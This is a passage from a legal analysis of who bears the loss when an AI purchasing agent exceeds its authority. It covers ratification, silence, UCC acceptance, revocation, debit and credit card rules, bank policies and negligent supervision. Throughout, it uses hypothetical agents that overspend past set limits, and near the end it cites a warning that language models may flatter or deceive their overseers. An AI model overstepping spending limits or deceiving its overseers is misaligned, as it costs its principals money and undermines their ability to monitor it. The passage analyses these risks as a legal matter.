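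*Combs* addresses the incentive problem by placing the burden on the supplier. A supplier that wants to rely on an unusual indemnity can, with little effort, email a named person at the company to confirm it. This seems fair when the supplier wrote the clause. It doesn't help the distributor whose login the agent used, because the distributor may not know which company was responsible, let alone whom to email.

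The Commercial Code's standard is probably the better one for facts in the company's own logs. Under it, a court would treat a company as knowing whatever reasonable routines would have brought to the attention of the person deciding whether to keep the goods. The company wouldn't have to read every entry, but it couldn't improve its legal position by having no routine. This would hold principals to a degree of diligence that the court in *Combs* refused to require. However, that court relied on the other party having information that the principal might not have, and with an AI agent's log, the principal usually has the information and the other party doesn't.

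## What if the principal says nothing, keeps the goods or pays the bill?

Suppose the purchasing manager learns on Monday that the agent bought 800 filters, means to call the supplier, and forgets. Silence ordinarily doesn't count as acceptance, so a seller can't create a contract by writing, "I'll assume you agree unless I hear from you." But an unauthorized order is different from an ordinary offer because somebody has already made a deal in the company's name, and the supplier may be acting on it.

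### When silence counts as approval

A court can treat silence as ratification if the principal knows the material facts, has had a fair chance to object, and a reasonable person would expect them to object if they disapproved. A manager who is in the hospital all week hasn't had a fair chance. The expectation to object is strongest when the principal can see that the supplier is about to spend money. If the supplier emails that it is starting a special production run for the extra 300 filters, and the manager reads the email but doesn't reply, she will struggle to argue later that she never agreed. An invoice from an unknown firm claiming that "your AI agent subscribed to our service" creates a much weaker expectation, because otherwise anyone could create contracts by sending invoices.

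A principal who stays silent can be liable even without ratifying the deal. Under § 2.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, someone who knows that others believe a deal is being made on their account, and might act on that belief, must take reasonable steps to correct it. If they don't, they can be liable to a third party who justifiably relied on the belief and lost out. This form of estoppel protects only the third party, so the silent company can't use it to demand the filters at $20, as it could if it had ratified the deal.

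The time for objecting runs from when the principal learns the facts. It has no general number of days, because its length depends on how quickly the goods change in value and how much waiting harms the other side. A day's delay matters a great deal in silver futures, but a buyer of air filters can probably take a week to find out what happened, unless the supplier asks for an answer sooner.

Delay can also lose the principal a deal it wants, because § 4.05 bars ratification after a deadline on which the third party's rights depend. Suppose a lease lets the tenant renew until June 30. An AI agent sends the renewal on June 29 without authority, and the tenant approves it on July 2. The approval is too late, because the landlord was entitled to know by June 30 whether it had a tenant. If a change in circumstances bars ratification instead, such as a doubling of filter prices, the third party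 may still choose to go ahead.

### Customers who didn't object to their brokers

Much of the US case law on silence comes from brokerage accounts, because brokers send customers a written confirmation of each trade. In the most extreme example, a construction company said nothing for four and a half years. Pollack (1993), in *In Re Drexel Burnham Lambert Group, Inc*, ruled on the company's claim that its broker, Drexel, had made about 3,000 unauthorized trades between September 1984 and April 1989. The company's president had wanted to trade precious metals, but Drexel also traded stock index futures, sugar and cattle in the account. Drexel mailed a confirmation of every trade and a statement every month. Under the account agreement, the company ratified a trade unless it objected in writing within two days of Drexel sending the confirmation, or within five days of Drexel sending the statement.

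The president said the broker's phone calls had misled him. On 113 occasions when there had been trades in the account, the broker reported that "nothing much was going on". The bankruptcy judge thought this needed a trial. Pollack reversed that decision and dismissed the claim, because the broker never mentioned a specific trade on the calls or told anyone to ignore the paperwork. The company's board had also appointed its comptroller to receive the confirmations and "acquiesce in" their correctness. He had auditing experience, reviewed them monthly and never objected.

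*Karlen v. Ray E. Friedman & Company Commodities* (Heaney, 1982) upheld a jury's finding that Merrill Karlen, a South Dakota rancher, and his wife had not ratified disputed trades made over about 13 months. The couple put $237,050 into two commodities accounts and got back about $14,500. Karlen received confirmations and monthly statements throughout, and kept depositing money. But he also phoned the broker at least 15 to 20 times to object, and in December 1974 he wrote a letter forbidding trades without his approval. The broker kept persuading him that everything was going to plan.

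The paperwork in Karlen's case was also hard to follow. The statements listed only closed trades, so the one for the end of 1974 showed a $1,000 profit in a year when he lost thousands. Heaney accepted that an inexperienced customer could read every page and still not know the state of his account. The decision is weaker authority than it may look, because an appeals court must respect a jury's view of the evidence, and Heaney acknowledged that some of the evidence favored the broker.

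In the summer of 1983, Harry Binder, who ran a jewelry-parts business, told his broker to sell some stock options, but the broker bought more. Binder complained orally to two executives, but his customer agreement made account statements binding unless he objected in writing within ten days. The trial judge awarded his company about $135,000 for the unauthorized trades. Lumbard (1991), in *Modern Settings, Inc. v. Prudential-Bache Securities, Inc*, reversed the award because the oral complaints weren't enough. He reasoned that a written deadline stops customers from waiting to see whether a trade makes money, and saves courts from deciding whose memory of a phone call is right. He left room for exceptions when a customer lacks the skill to read the statements, citing *Karlen*, or when the broker's assurances led the customer to delay complaining.

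A customer can say yes to an unauthorized trade without ratifying it. On June 8, 1982, a broker switched Dennis Herman's bet that silver would fall to a bet that it would rise, and told him that evening that he had lost about $7,300. Herman answered, "O.K., fine, let's ride with it," but rejected the trades eight days later, after speaking to a lawyer. In *Herman v. T. & S. Commodities, Inc.*, Sand (1984) found no ratification, mainly because Herman hadn't known that he could refuse the trades and leave the broker with the loss. But Sand refused to compensate him for losses after June 9, because Herman was an experienced investor who knew by then that his losses were growing and could have complained or closed the position.

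Splitting the loss this way seems fairer than making everything depend on ratification. Herman didn't have to pay for a decision he never properly made, but he, rather than the broker, bore the loss from the week he spent watching the market. A court could do the same with an AI agent that keeps buying. The deployer might not have to pay for the first unauthorized order, but might have to pay for later ones it could easily have prevented after learning about the first.

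### Are an AI agent's notifications like trade confirmations?

Like a trade confirmation, an AI agent's notification arrives soon after the transaction, usually goes to a particular person, and lets that person object before the consequences grow. If a manager opens a notification that reads "Ordered 800 filters at $20 from Acme, total $16,000, delivery Monday" and does nothing for a month, the brokerage cases are a fair guide to how a court might treat her silence.

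The brokerage customers who lost had signed agreements that set a deadline for objecting and, in Drexel's case, expressly treated silence as ratification. The filter company's situation differs mainly because it has no such agreement with its supplier. Its AI provider might put one in the terms of service, but this would mostly help the provider, because the supplier isn't a party to those terms. The supplier's order confirmation is a closer equivalent, especially if the two companies have agreed that orders become final unless the buyer objects within, say, five business days.

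Brokers also tend to tell customers explicitly what to do. In *Robertson v. Clayton Brokerage Co. of St. Louis* (1984), a federal case from Georgia, the broker's notice told customers whom to contact about a mistake and included a warning that failing to do so would ratify the trades. A message such as "All done! Your filters are on the way" does neither. Under the reasoning in *Herman*, a user who doesn't know that they can refuse the order may not have ratified it by doing nothing. The requirement that the user know this comes from the federal commodities regulator, however, so a court hearing a dispute over filters need not adopt it.

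When a principal stays silent, it also matters who received the notice. In *Evanston Bank v. Conticommodity Services, Inc*, Moran (1985) considered a bank that lost over $1.2 million in about a year of commodities trading. From January to May 1982, its account averaged almost 300 trades a month, up from about 23 a month in the second half of 1981. The daily confirmations went to the bank's cashier. The board had authorized him to "acquiesce in" them, in almost the same words as the construction company's resolution, but he testified that his only job was to enter the figures in the ledger and file the paper. Moran sent the case to trial instead of ruling that the bank's silence had ratified the trades.

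Many companies will route their AI agents' notifications to someone like that cashier, or to a channel that nobody reads. They can cite *Evanston Bank*, but relying on it is risky because Moran decided only that the question needed a trial. If a company names a person to review its agent's purchases, as the construction company did, a court will probably give weight to that appointment.

### Statutes that turn inaction into a result

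Under article 1843 of the Louisiana Civil Code, a person tacitly ratifies an obligation that someone else incurred on their behalf without authority when they know of the obligation and accept its benefit. The article sets no time limit. Silence alone is not enough, because the principal has to accept a benefit. A Louisiana company that leaves an unauthorized order unanswered and then refuses delivery has not tacitly ratified the order under this wording. Because the article requires knowledge of "an obligation", a company that knew it owed $16,000 but had never heard of the indemnity could argue that it ratified only the obligation to pay.

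Under § 2-606 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as published in Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-606*, a buyer accepts goods by telling the seller, after a reasonable opportunity to inspect them, that they conform to the contract or that the buyer will keep them anyway. A buyer also accepts by failing to reject the goods effectively after having that opportunity, or by doing anything inconsistent with the seller's ownership. To reject goods effectively, the buyer must notify the seller within a reasonable time after delivery. Counting filters takes an hour, so the reasonable time for rejecting an excess quantity should be fairly short.

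Under the official comment reproduced in D.C. Council's *Uniform Commercial Code Comment*, payment after delivery suggests acceptance but is never conclusive. Using the goods can count as acceptance even while the buyer insists that it has rejected them. The comment also lets a buyer accept on stated conditions, so a buyer that says "we'll keep the filters if you drop the indemnity" hasn't accepted them with the indemnity. A buyer can accept part of a delivery, but only in whole commercial units. If the unit is a sealed carton of 12, a buyer that uses 100 filters has accepted nine cartons, or 108 filters.

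Under § 2-607, which the West Virginia Legislature publishes as *Effect of acceptance; notice of breach; burden of establishing breach after acceptance*, a buyer must pay the contract price for any goods it accepts and can no longer reject them. If the buyer knew when it accepted the goods that they didn't conform to the contract, it can't revoke its acceptance on that ground unless it reasonably assumed that the seller would fix the problem. It can still claim damages for defects, but only if it notifies the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers them or should have discovered them.

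Acceptance under § 2-606 doesn't determine whether the agent had authority. It means taking goods under a contract, so a company that denies there was a contract will say the section doesn't apply. In practice, the same conduct often proves both acceptance and ratification. A buyer that knows its agent ordered 800 filters and starts installing them has taken the goods and given the supplier good evidence of ratification.

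For forged or altered checks, § 4-406 of the Code, set out in West Virginia Legislature's *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration*, requires a customer who receives a bank statement to examine it with reasonable promptness and promptly report any unauthorized payment it should have revealed. If the customer doesn't, the bank can refuse to reimburse that payment only if it proves that the failure caused it a loss. The customer also bears the loss from later checks by the same wrongdoer if the bank pays them in good faith after the customer has had a reasonable time, of at most 30 days, to review the first statement and before the bank receives a report.

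Suppose a customer's bank statement arrives on June 1 and shows a forged check. The same forger cashes another on June 10 and a third on July 15, and the customer reports the first on July 20. If the full 30 days was a reasonable time to review the statement, the repeat-forgery rule makes the customer bear the loss from the July 15 check but not the June 10 one. If the bank was also careless and this substantially contributed to the loss, the bank and the customer share that loss. If the bank acted in bad faith, neither the repeat-forgery rule nor the loss-sharing rule protects it. After a year, the customer can't make the bank reimburse an unreported forgery, whether or not either of them was careful.

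Section 4-406 doesn't apply to an AI agent's purchase orders, and separate rules cover card payments and bank transfers. But its rule on repeated forgeries would suit software that keeps making the same mistake, since prompt reporting is most valuable when it prevents the next loss. The official comment, also published by the D.C. Council, gives this as the reason for a fixed time limit. It says the 1990 revision raised the limit from 14 days to 30 because people were writing many more checks. It also warns against applying the 30-day limit to a single forgery, where the time allowed depends on the circumstances. The New York State Senate's *Customer's Duty to Discover and Report Unauthorized Signature or Alteration* (2014) still has the older wording.

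The comment also suggests a sensible test for an AI agent's notifications. A bank may list each check by number, amount and date, but a customer who couldn't reasonably have discovered the problem from those details keeps the right to complain. If a thief changes only the payee's name, for example, a statement without names won't reveal it. Similarly, a notification that gives only the price and quantity of the filters would start the time limit for objecting to the quantity but not to the indemnity. Posting the full contract online might be enough to start it for both, though. Chapman, a US law firm, describes a woman who lost her claim over withdrawals by her estranged husband, partly because she could have seen the transactions online well before her 30-day review period ended.

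UETA § 10, by contrast, lets an individual undo a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. A homeowner who types 80 filters instead of 8 into a store's AI sales assistant, with no confirmation screen, could use this rule. On learning of the error, she must promptly tell the store about it and say that she did not intend to order 80. She must also take reasonable steps to return the filters, or destroy them if the store asks. She must not have used or benefited from them, so she could lose the right by installing even one.

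The store can't remove this right by contract, but it can avoid the situation by adding a confirmation screen. The filter company can't use § 10 to escape its own order, because its software made the mistake. Under the official comment, any security procedure the parties agreed on and the general law of mistake govern errors by an electronic agent. New York is the only state that hasn't adopted UETA, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, so a New York customer may have to rely on the law of mistake too.

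### Paying for a benefit without accepting the contract

A company that uses goods without knowing enough to ratify the order may still have to pay for them. Under the law of restitution, someone who keeps a benefit may have to return it or pay what it is worth if keeping it for nothing would be unjust. The contract doesn't set the amount, and its other terms don't apply. If the agent agreed to pay $20 each for filters that normally sell for $17, and the company used 100 of them before learning of the unauthorized terms, it might owe $1,700 instead of $2,000, and it would owe no indemnity.

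Restitution makes the rule on ignorance easier to defend. In *Martin v. Hickman*, the buyer kept a house without having to honor a promise his agent had made to get it. If the house was worth more than he paid, restitution could in principle give the seller the difference without enforcing a promise the buyer didn't know about. It also reduces what a principal can gain by not checking what its agent promised, although a company that chose not to know may have ratified the whole deal anyway.

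Restitution is harder to justify when the company had no chance to refuse the benefit. If an AI agent has a contractor repaint the lobby over a weekend, the company can't return the paint, and using the lobby on Monday doesn't show that it wanted the work. A court might still order payment if the company had already planned to repaint, because the work saved it that expense. Boxed filters are a simpler case because the company can return them until somebody installs them.

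### The filter order over 45 days

Suppose the supplier knew about the 500-unit cap, so the order did not bind the company when the agent placed it. The filters arrive on Monday, day 1. The manager learns the quantity and price that afternoon. She hasn't read the order confirmation, so she doesn't know about the indemnity.

On day 1, the manager rejects the order by emailing the supplier, "We didn't approve this order. Please collect all 800." The company has refused to ratify and owes nothing for the filters, though it should take reasonable care of them until the supplier collects them. It has probably lost the right to insist on the $20 price, because under the comment to § 2-606, a buyer who has rejected goods can't later accept them unless the seller offers them again or shows that it is keeping the offer open.

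If the supplier had not known about the cap, the order would probably have been binding from the start, and the same email would be a breach of contract. The company still wouldn't automatically owe $16,000. If the supplier could resell the filters for $18 each, its basic loss would be $1,600.

On day 3, a maintenance crew takes 100 filters from the pile and installs them. The company can no longer return those 100 unused, and it has weakened its rejection of the rest. The supplier will argue that the company had no right to use any filters except under the order, so using some of them approved all 800. That argument is strong if the manager told the crew to go ahead. It is much weaker if the crew didn't know about the dispute and had no power to approve purchases, in which case the company should owe only the value of the filters it used.

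The manager can still limit the damage by writing to the supplier the same day. She could explain the mistake, offer to pay for the 100, and repeat that the company wants the other 700 collected. If she says nothing, the supplier may reasonably conclude that the company has changed its mind.

On day 20, the accounts department pays the full $16,000. Payment isn't conclusive, but the company has now used some of the filters, kept the rest for almost three weeks and paid for all of them. If someone who knew the quantity approved the payment, a court would very likely find that the company ratified the purchase of 800 at $20. The company could then no longer return the other 700 just because there were too many. Paying $2,000 with a note saying "for the 100 filters we installed" would have been far safer.

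If payment software matched the invoice to the delivery count and sent the money automatically, the payment is little evidence of what anybody decided. The company's position would then depend on how soon the manager noticed the payment and whether she asked for the money back.

On day 45, a company lawyer finds the indemnity clause. The approval on day 20 did not cover the clause if the company neither knew about it nor deliberately avoided finding out. The supplier will point out that the confirmation had been in the company's mailbox the whole time, and the Massachusetts decisions about people who kept documents without reading them make this a serious argument. But if the company can show that it was unaware of the clause, it can still refuse the contract. It would offer to return the 700 unused filters, ask for $14,000 back, and let the supplier keep up to $2,000 for the value of the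 other 100.

Keeping all 800 without the clause would require a new deal, but a supplier that doesn't want 700 filters back might well agree to one. In the meantime, the crew has to stop installing filters, because the company now knows about the clause. No statute sets a deadline for the lawyer's response. A week to get advice is probably reasonable while the filters are safe in a warehouse, but another month of silence would be hard to justify.

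## Who bears the loss when an agent's access could have been withdrawn?

After a company decides what to do with the 800 filters its AI agent ordered, the agent can still order more. The company can usually stop it within minutes, but may still have to pay for later orders if it doesn't tell the right people. Under agency law, liability depends on whether the agent and the suppliers knew that the agent's authority had ended, while under the federal rules on consumer bank accounts it depends mainly on whether the customer told the bank.

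### How authority ends

Sections 3.06 to 3.11 of the Restatement cover how an agent's authority ends. In the simplest cases, it ends on an agreed date or when the principal revokes it. Under § 3.09, it also ends when circumstances change so much that the agent should realize the principal no longer wants the act. If the factory that needed the filters burns down on Thursday, a human buyer who has heard the news has no authority to order more on Friday, even if nobody canceled the instruction. An AI agent might still place the order if no one told it about the fire.

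Under §§ 3.07 and 3.08, a principal's death or loss of mental capacity ends an agent's actual authority only when the agent has notice of it. Older common law generally ended the authority at death, whether or not the agent knew. The newer rule protects human agents who carry on in good faith, but it could produce odd results with software. A household shopping agent could keep buying dog food for months after its user died, and by analogy the estate would owe for those purchases until someone notified the agent.

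A revocation also takes effect when the agent has notice of it, and it isn't obvious when software has notice. A company may run 20 copies of one purchasing agent, each working from the instructions it received when its session began. If an administrator changes the central prompt at noon, a copy that started at 11:50 may still be following the old instructions at 12:10. If the copy is treated strictly like a human buyer, it still has actual authority. Canceling its credentials, which a later section covers, would stop the order even if the copy had not received the new instructions.

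### Suppliers who haven't heard

Under § 3.11, apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized, even if actual authority has already ended.

An older English example is *Drew v Nunn* (1879). Nunn had led Drew, a tradesman, to understand that his wife could buy goods on his account. After Nunn became insane, his wife kept ordering and Drew, who didn't know about the illness, kept supplying her. Nunn recovered and refused to pay, but the Court of Appeal held him liable. Lord Justice Brett thought that the insanity had ended the wife's actual authority. Both men were innocent, but Brett put the loss on Nunn because his representation had led to it. Nunn had been too ill to warn anyone, so a company that could have emailed its suppliers has a much weaker case than he did.

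Apparent authority ends separately for each supplier, so it is harder to revoke when an agent deals with hundreds of them. Suppose the filter company withdraws its agent's authority at 5 p.m. on Friday and emails all 300 suppliers, but 20 of the emails bounce. At 6 p.m. a forgotten copy of the agent sends every supplier a $1,000 order. The company can refuse to honor the orders sent to the 280 suppliers that received the email. It probably has to honor the other 20, which total $20,000.

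An email should count as notice if it goes to the address the supplier gave for that purpose, even if the supplier's ordering software never reads it. A failed login to the supplier's portal is much weaker notice, because it shows only that the agent's password didn't work, and passwords often expire.

### Three tolerated orders and a disputed fourth

A principal can also enlarge an agent's authority without meaning to. DeMott's point about repeated acquiescence applies to a company that objects only after letting its agent exceed the spending limit several times.

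Suppose the company tells every supplier in its vendor terms that its software may order up to $10,000 and that a manager must confirm anything larger. Over three months, the agent sends one supplier orders for $11,000, $12,000 and $13,000. No manager confirms them, and the company pays each invoice without comment. The agent then orders $14,000 of filters, and the company refuses to pay.

The supplier should probably win. It knew about the limit, but it had seen the company ignore it three times, and the fourth order was only slightly larger than the third. The supplier's case would be much weaker if the fourth order were for $60,000, because a company that overlooks an excess of 30% hasn't suggested that it will accept an order of any size.

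A second supplier that has read the vendor terms but never received an oversized order can't use this argument and would need to show that the agent had actual authority. A human buyer whose manager hadn't objected to three oversized orders might reasonably conclude that the manager no longer cared about the limit. Actual authority is harder to show for an AI agent whose prompt repeats the $10,000 limit at the start of each session, because the company has then restated the limit after every oversized order. It is easier to show if the agent keeps a memory of past orders and the company's responses to them.

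The company may reply that its payment software paid the first three invoices and that no employee noticed the excess. That is a good answer to a claim of actual authority, because nobody at the company chose to tolerate the excess, but it is a poor answer to the first supplier, which saw three payments and could not have known that a machine had made them.

### Debit cards and bank transfers

In the US, Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what a consumer can lose through an "unauthorized" bank transfer or debit card transaction. Under the definition Lexaris reproduces, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, password or other means of access, unless the consumer has told the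 bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes official comments on it. Its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* covers a family member or co-worker who has permission to make transfers and exceeds that permission. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers until the bank is notified. If a father lends his daughter a debit card for $50 of groceries and finds that she has spent $400, he has no claim against the bank.

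If an AI agent is in the daughter's position, its user has to tell the bank. Ordering the agent to stop, or disconnecting it in the provider's app, would revoke its authority under agency law but wouldn't satisfy this comment. Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer can give notice by phone, in writing or at a branch, and the notice counts once the customer has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never receives it.

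A customer who benefits from a transfer can lose a claim even after notifying the bank. If the agent buys a coat and the customer wears it, the transfer doesn't meet the definition of unauthorized. This is true even if the customer didn't know how the agent bought the coat, whereas ratification requires knowledge of the material facts. A customer who wants the money back therefore has reason not to wear the coat.

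When a transfer is unauthorized, the customer's liability depends on how quickly they report it:

- If they notify the bank within two business days of learning that the card or other means of access was lost or stolen, they bear at most $50.
- If they take longer, they bear at most $500. The part above $50 covers only transfers after the two days that the bank proves an earlier report would have prevented.
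- If an unauthorized transfer appears on a statement and they don't report it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement, they can bear the full amount of later transfers that a timely report would have prevented.

A bank must extend these deadlines if extenuating circumstances, such as a stay in the hospital, caused the delay.

These limits give little protection to a customer whose agent overspends. Until the customer notifies the bank, the agent's transfers don't count as unauthorized, so the customer bears the whole loss. After notice, the customer should bear none of the loss from later transfers, provided they don't benefit from them. The $50 and $500 limits matter more when a criminal steals the login from the agent's provider, or when the agent finds a banking password that the customer never gave it.

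Business accounts have less protection. Goodwin explains that under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a business and its bank can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the business even if nobody authorized it. A purchasing agent that pays a supplier through the company's usual login would normally pass such a procedure, so the filter company shouldn't expect a refund from its bank.

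### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z cap a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, and the cardholder owes nothing for such use after notifying the issuer. But "unauthorized" is defined more narrowly here, as use by someone with no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably makes the cardholder liable for an agent that exceeds its instructions, since a merchant that receives a valid card number sees nothing wrong.

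A cardholder who has warned the issuer can still be liable for purchases made with apparent authority. In *Walker Bank & Trust v. Jones* (1983), a woman told her bank that she would no longer pay for her husband's purchases on her account, but he still had a card with his own name on it. The Utah Supreme Court held that the card gave him apparent authority in the eyes of merchants, so his later purchases weren't unauthorized. This result is hard to reconcile with a statute that encourages cardholders to notify the issuer, and only the issuer could have blocked the account. The decision is also an imperfect precedent for AI agents, because an agent that enters its user's card number doesn't show the merchant a card with its own name on it. A user can avoid the apparent authority argument by asking the issuer to cancel the number instead of just reporting the agent.

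Credit cards also protect users because, as Goodwin points out, a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. A user who refuses the delivery may therefore get the money back even if the agent had authority to buy. The merchant usually bears the loss, and Goodwin expects some users to describe ordinary regret as a delivery problem. Such a dispute should fail if the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered and the user kept it.

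### Is an AI agent "a person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's view that AI agents have no legal personhood in the United States. A lawyer could fit an agent into the regulation in three ways.

First, a court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, which would mean the consumer initiated every transfer. Second, it could treat the provider, which is an organization, as the person who received the login and made the transfers. Third, it could hold that no person other than the consumer initiated the transfer, so the definition of "unauthorized" wouldn't apply.

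All three readings leave the user with the loss from transfers made before the user notifies the bank, but they differ on later transfers. If the provider counts as the person, the user's notice works as it would for a family member, and the bank has to refund later transfers. If the agent is a tool, or no person made the transfer, a bank could argue that the notice changed nothing and that later transfers don't qualify for a refund either.

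Under that argument, someone who trusted a cousin would have more protection than someone who trusted a program, and the regulation's purpose doesn't support that difference. The provider reading avoids the difference and stays close to the text when the agent runs on a company's servers, but it works less well when the agent runs on the user's own laptop. In that case, a court would have to stretch the meaning of "person" or find that the bank made some other kind of error. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes that banks also have to correct an "incorrect" transfer, but a bank that sent the amount the agent requested can say it made no mistake.

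The CFPB hasn't resolved the question. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. In August 2025, the bureau asked who may act as a consumer's "representative" under its rules on personal financial data. In *Agentic Commerce Is Coming, but Regulation Meant for Humans Will Slow It Down* (2026), the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called on the bureau to clarify that using an agent doesn't waive every right to have errors corrected. The bureau's 2026 agenda includes a change to Regulation E, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing Planned Rulemakings* (2026), but it concerns disclosures for remittances, or transfers that consumers send abroad.

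### A $200 budget and a $900 order

Suppose a user gives an AI shopping agent a card number and tells it to spend up to $200 on winter clothes. The agent spends $900 on day one. The user notices on day three. On day ten the agent places a second order, for $400. The user leaves both parcels unopened, except where noted in the table. The figures show what the user bears before any refund from the merchant or claim against the provider, and the last two rows show a theft for comparison.

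| What happens | Debit card or bank transfer | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells only the agent to stop | $1,300 | $1,300, or $50 if the agent had no apparent authority |
| The user tells the bank or card issuer on day three | $900 | $900 to $1,300, or $50 if the agent had no apparent authority |
| The user tells the bank or issuer on day three but wears the clothes from the second order | $1,300 | $1,300, or $450 if the agent had no apparent authority |
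| A thief makes both purchases with a stolen card, and the user reports the theft on day three, on learning of it | $50 | $50 |
| The same thief, but the user waits until day eleven to report | Up to $450 | $50 |

In the second row, a phone call to the bank saves the debit-card user $400 but doesn't help with the first order. Under the official comment, the user is liable for that whole transfer, not just the $200 they agreed to, so any dispute over the other $700 is between the user and the merchant or provider.

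The range in the credit-card column depends on whether a court follows *Walker Bank*. If it doesn't, the user owes $900. If it does, the agent's apparent authority could survive the call to the issuer, and the user would also owe the $400. The $50 figures depend on the merchant having had some reason to doubt the agent's authority, which will be uncommon when an agent checks out with its user's own card details.

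In the last row, the debit-card user owes up to $50 for the first purchase and $400 for the second, because more than two business days have passed and an earlier report would have stopped the second purchase. So a user who is slow to report a thief may still lose much less than one who reports an overspending agent the day they notice.

The user can lose less than the table suggests by returning the parcels. If the merchant refuses a return, a user who paid by credit card and never accepted the goods can still try to dispute the charge. A user who paid by plain bank transfer has no comparable federal right to reject a purchase, so the agent's choice of payment method can cost its user money. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that agents looking for lower fees may send payments through new systems, including some built on cryptocurrency, that lack the card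 networks' protections.

### What banks and card networks have done in 2026

Several large banks have restricted outside agents in response to these risks. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions, though some outside services can still read account data. Bank of America has limited agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that agents authorize, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents until its own protective tools are ready.

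In November, banks also changed their contracts. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Citi now holds customers responsible for what outside AI tools do with their accounts, even if a hacker takes over the tool or steals the login from it. PNC and Citizens issued similar warnings after JPMorgan and Bank of America announced comparable policies. The banks said they would not reverse transactions that automated assistants initiated, even mistaken ones. The extra liability doesn't apply to Citi's own AI agents.

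When an agent makes a mistake before the customer contacts the bank, these terms add little to the official comment. They look much easier to challenge if a bank uses them to refuse a refund for transfers made after notice or by a hacker. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let customers sign away its protections, and the official comments don't let a bank increase a customer's liability for carelessness such as writing a PIN on a debit card. Even if a bank argues that the hacker used access the customer had chosen to share, the exclusion in Regulation E covers only the person who received the login from the customer, which here is the AI provider.

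In December 2026, California regulators were examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shifted losses to customers who let AI agents use their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

The banks have a fair point about information. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized. It then can't tell a $900 mistake from a $900 purchase the shopper wanted. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel would have AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The information problem could also justify Citi's exception for its own agents, since Citi can check what customers told those agents.

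But the banks also have a commercial reason to restrict agents. Albu cites an estimate that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, and that paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. An agent that moves its user's idle cash to a better account threatens the banks' profits even if it never makes a mistake.

The card networks have mostly tried to make agents' purchases easier to verify. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions, and keep records. Goodwin cautions that following the network's rules doesn't protect those companies from their own users' claims. The major networks also promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions, which improves on the $50 cap but doesn't apply if the agent's purchase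 counts as authorized.

American Express goes further and promises to cover agents' errors. Under its terms in *The next generation of commerce*, the agent must be registered with the company and must send it the purchase instructions that the cardholder authenticated. The cardholder must first try to return the goods where possible. If the instructions set a $200 limit for the winter clothes, the whole $900 could qualify, along with reasonable related charges. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. American Express must have the instructions before anyone disputes the charge, so the protection doesn't help a user who typed the $200 limit into an unregistered agent.

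## Is someone who could have stopped the system liable for not stopping it?

Suppose the filter company's AI agent places its order on a Saturday morning and the supplier will ship on Sunday. The purchasing manager has a cancel button on her phone, and an engineer at the provider can suspend the agent's account. Both see a warning that the order exceeds the limit, and neither does anything. Both could have stopped the order, but that doesn't mean both had a legal duty to.

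Under US tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, people have no general duty to protect others from harm, even when it would be easy. A passer-by who sees a shopping cart rolling towards a parked car needn't grab it. But the rule doesn't protect the person who set the cart rolling. A company that puts an AI agent to work has likewise created the risk, so it must ordinarily use reasonable care to control the agent. The rule is more likely to protect someone who only had the power to stop the agent, such as a parent company or an investor with a veto.

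Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial harm, especially between businesses that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. A supplier that wants its $16,000 will normally sue on the order itself. Negligence is more useful to people the system injures or whose property it damages, and most of the closest cases involve bodily injury, property damage or a regulator.

### Supervising the agent

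Section 7.05 of the Restatement makes a principal liable for harm that results from its own carelessness in choosing, training, keeping or supervising an agent. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025) gives the example of someone who hires a pizza driver knowing that he always drives blindfolded. The employer is liable if the driver hits a car. Telling him to take the blindfold off would do little to protect the employer if the employer knew he ignored such instructions.

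A claim for failing to stop the system avoids two problems that complicate ratification. The claim concerns the principal's own conduct, so it doesn't matter whether the agent had authority. It also matters little whether software can be an agent, because ordinary negligence law applies nearly the same test to a company that runs a dangerous machine.

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies these rules to AI agents. A deployer that picks an unsuitable agent for a task may be liable for negligent selection, and one that fails to monitor it may be liable for negligent supervision. If the agent hands subtasks to other agents, Gabison and Xian would usually treat choosing those agents badly as a failure of supervision. They also warn that language models can flatter or deceive the people who oversee them, which makes monitoring less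 reliable.

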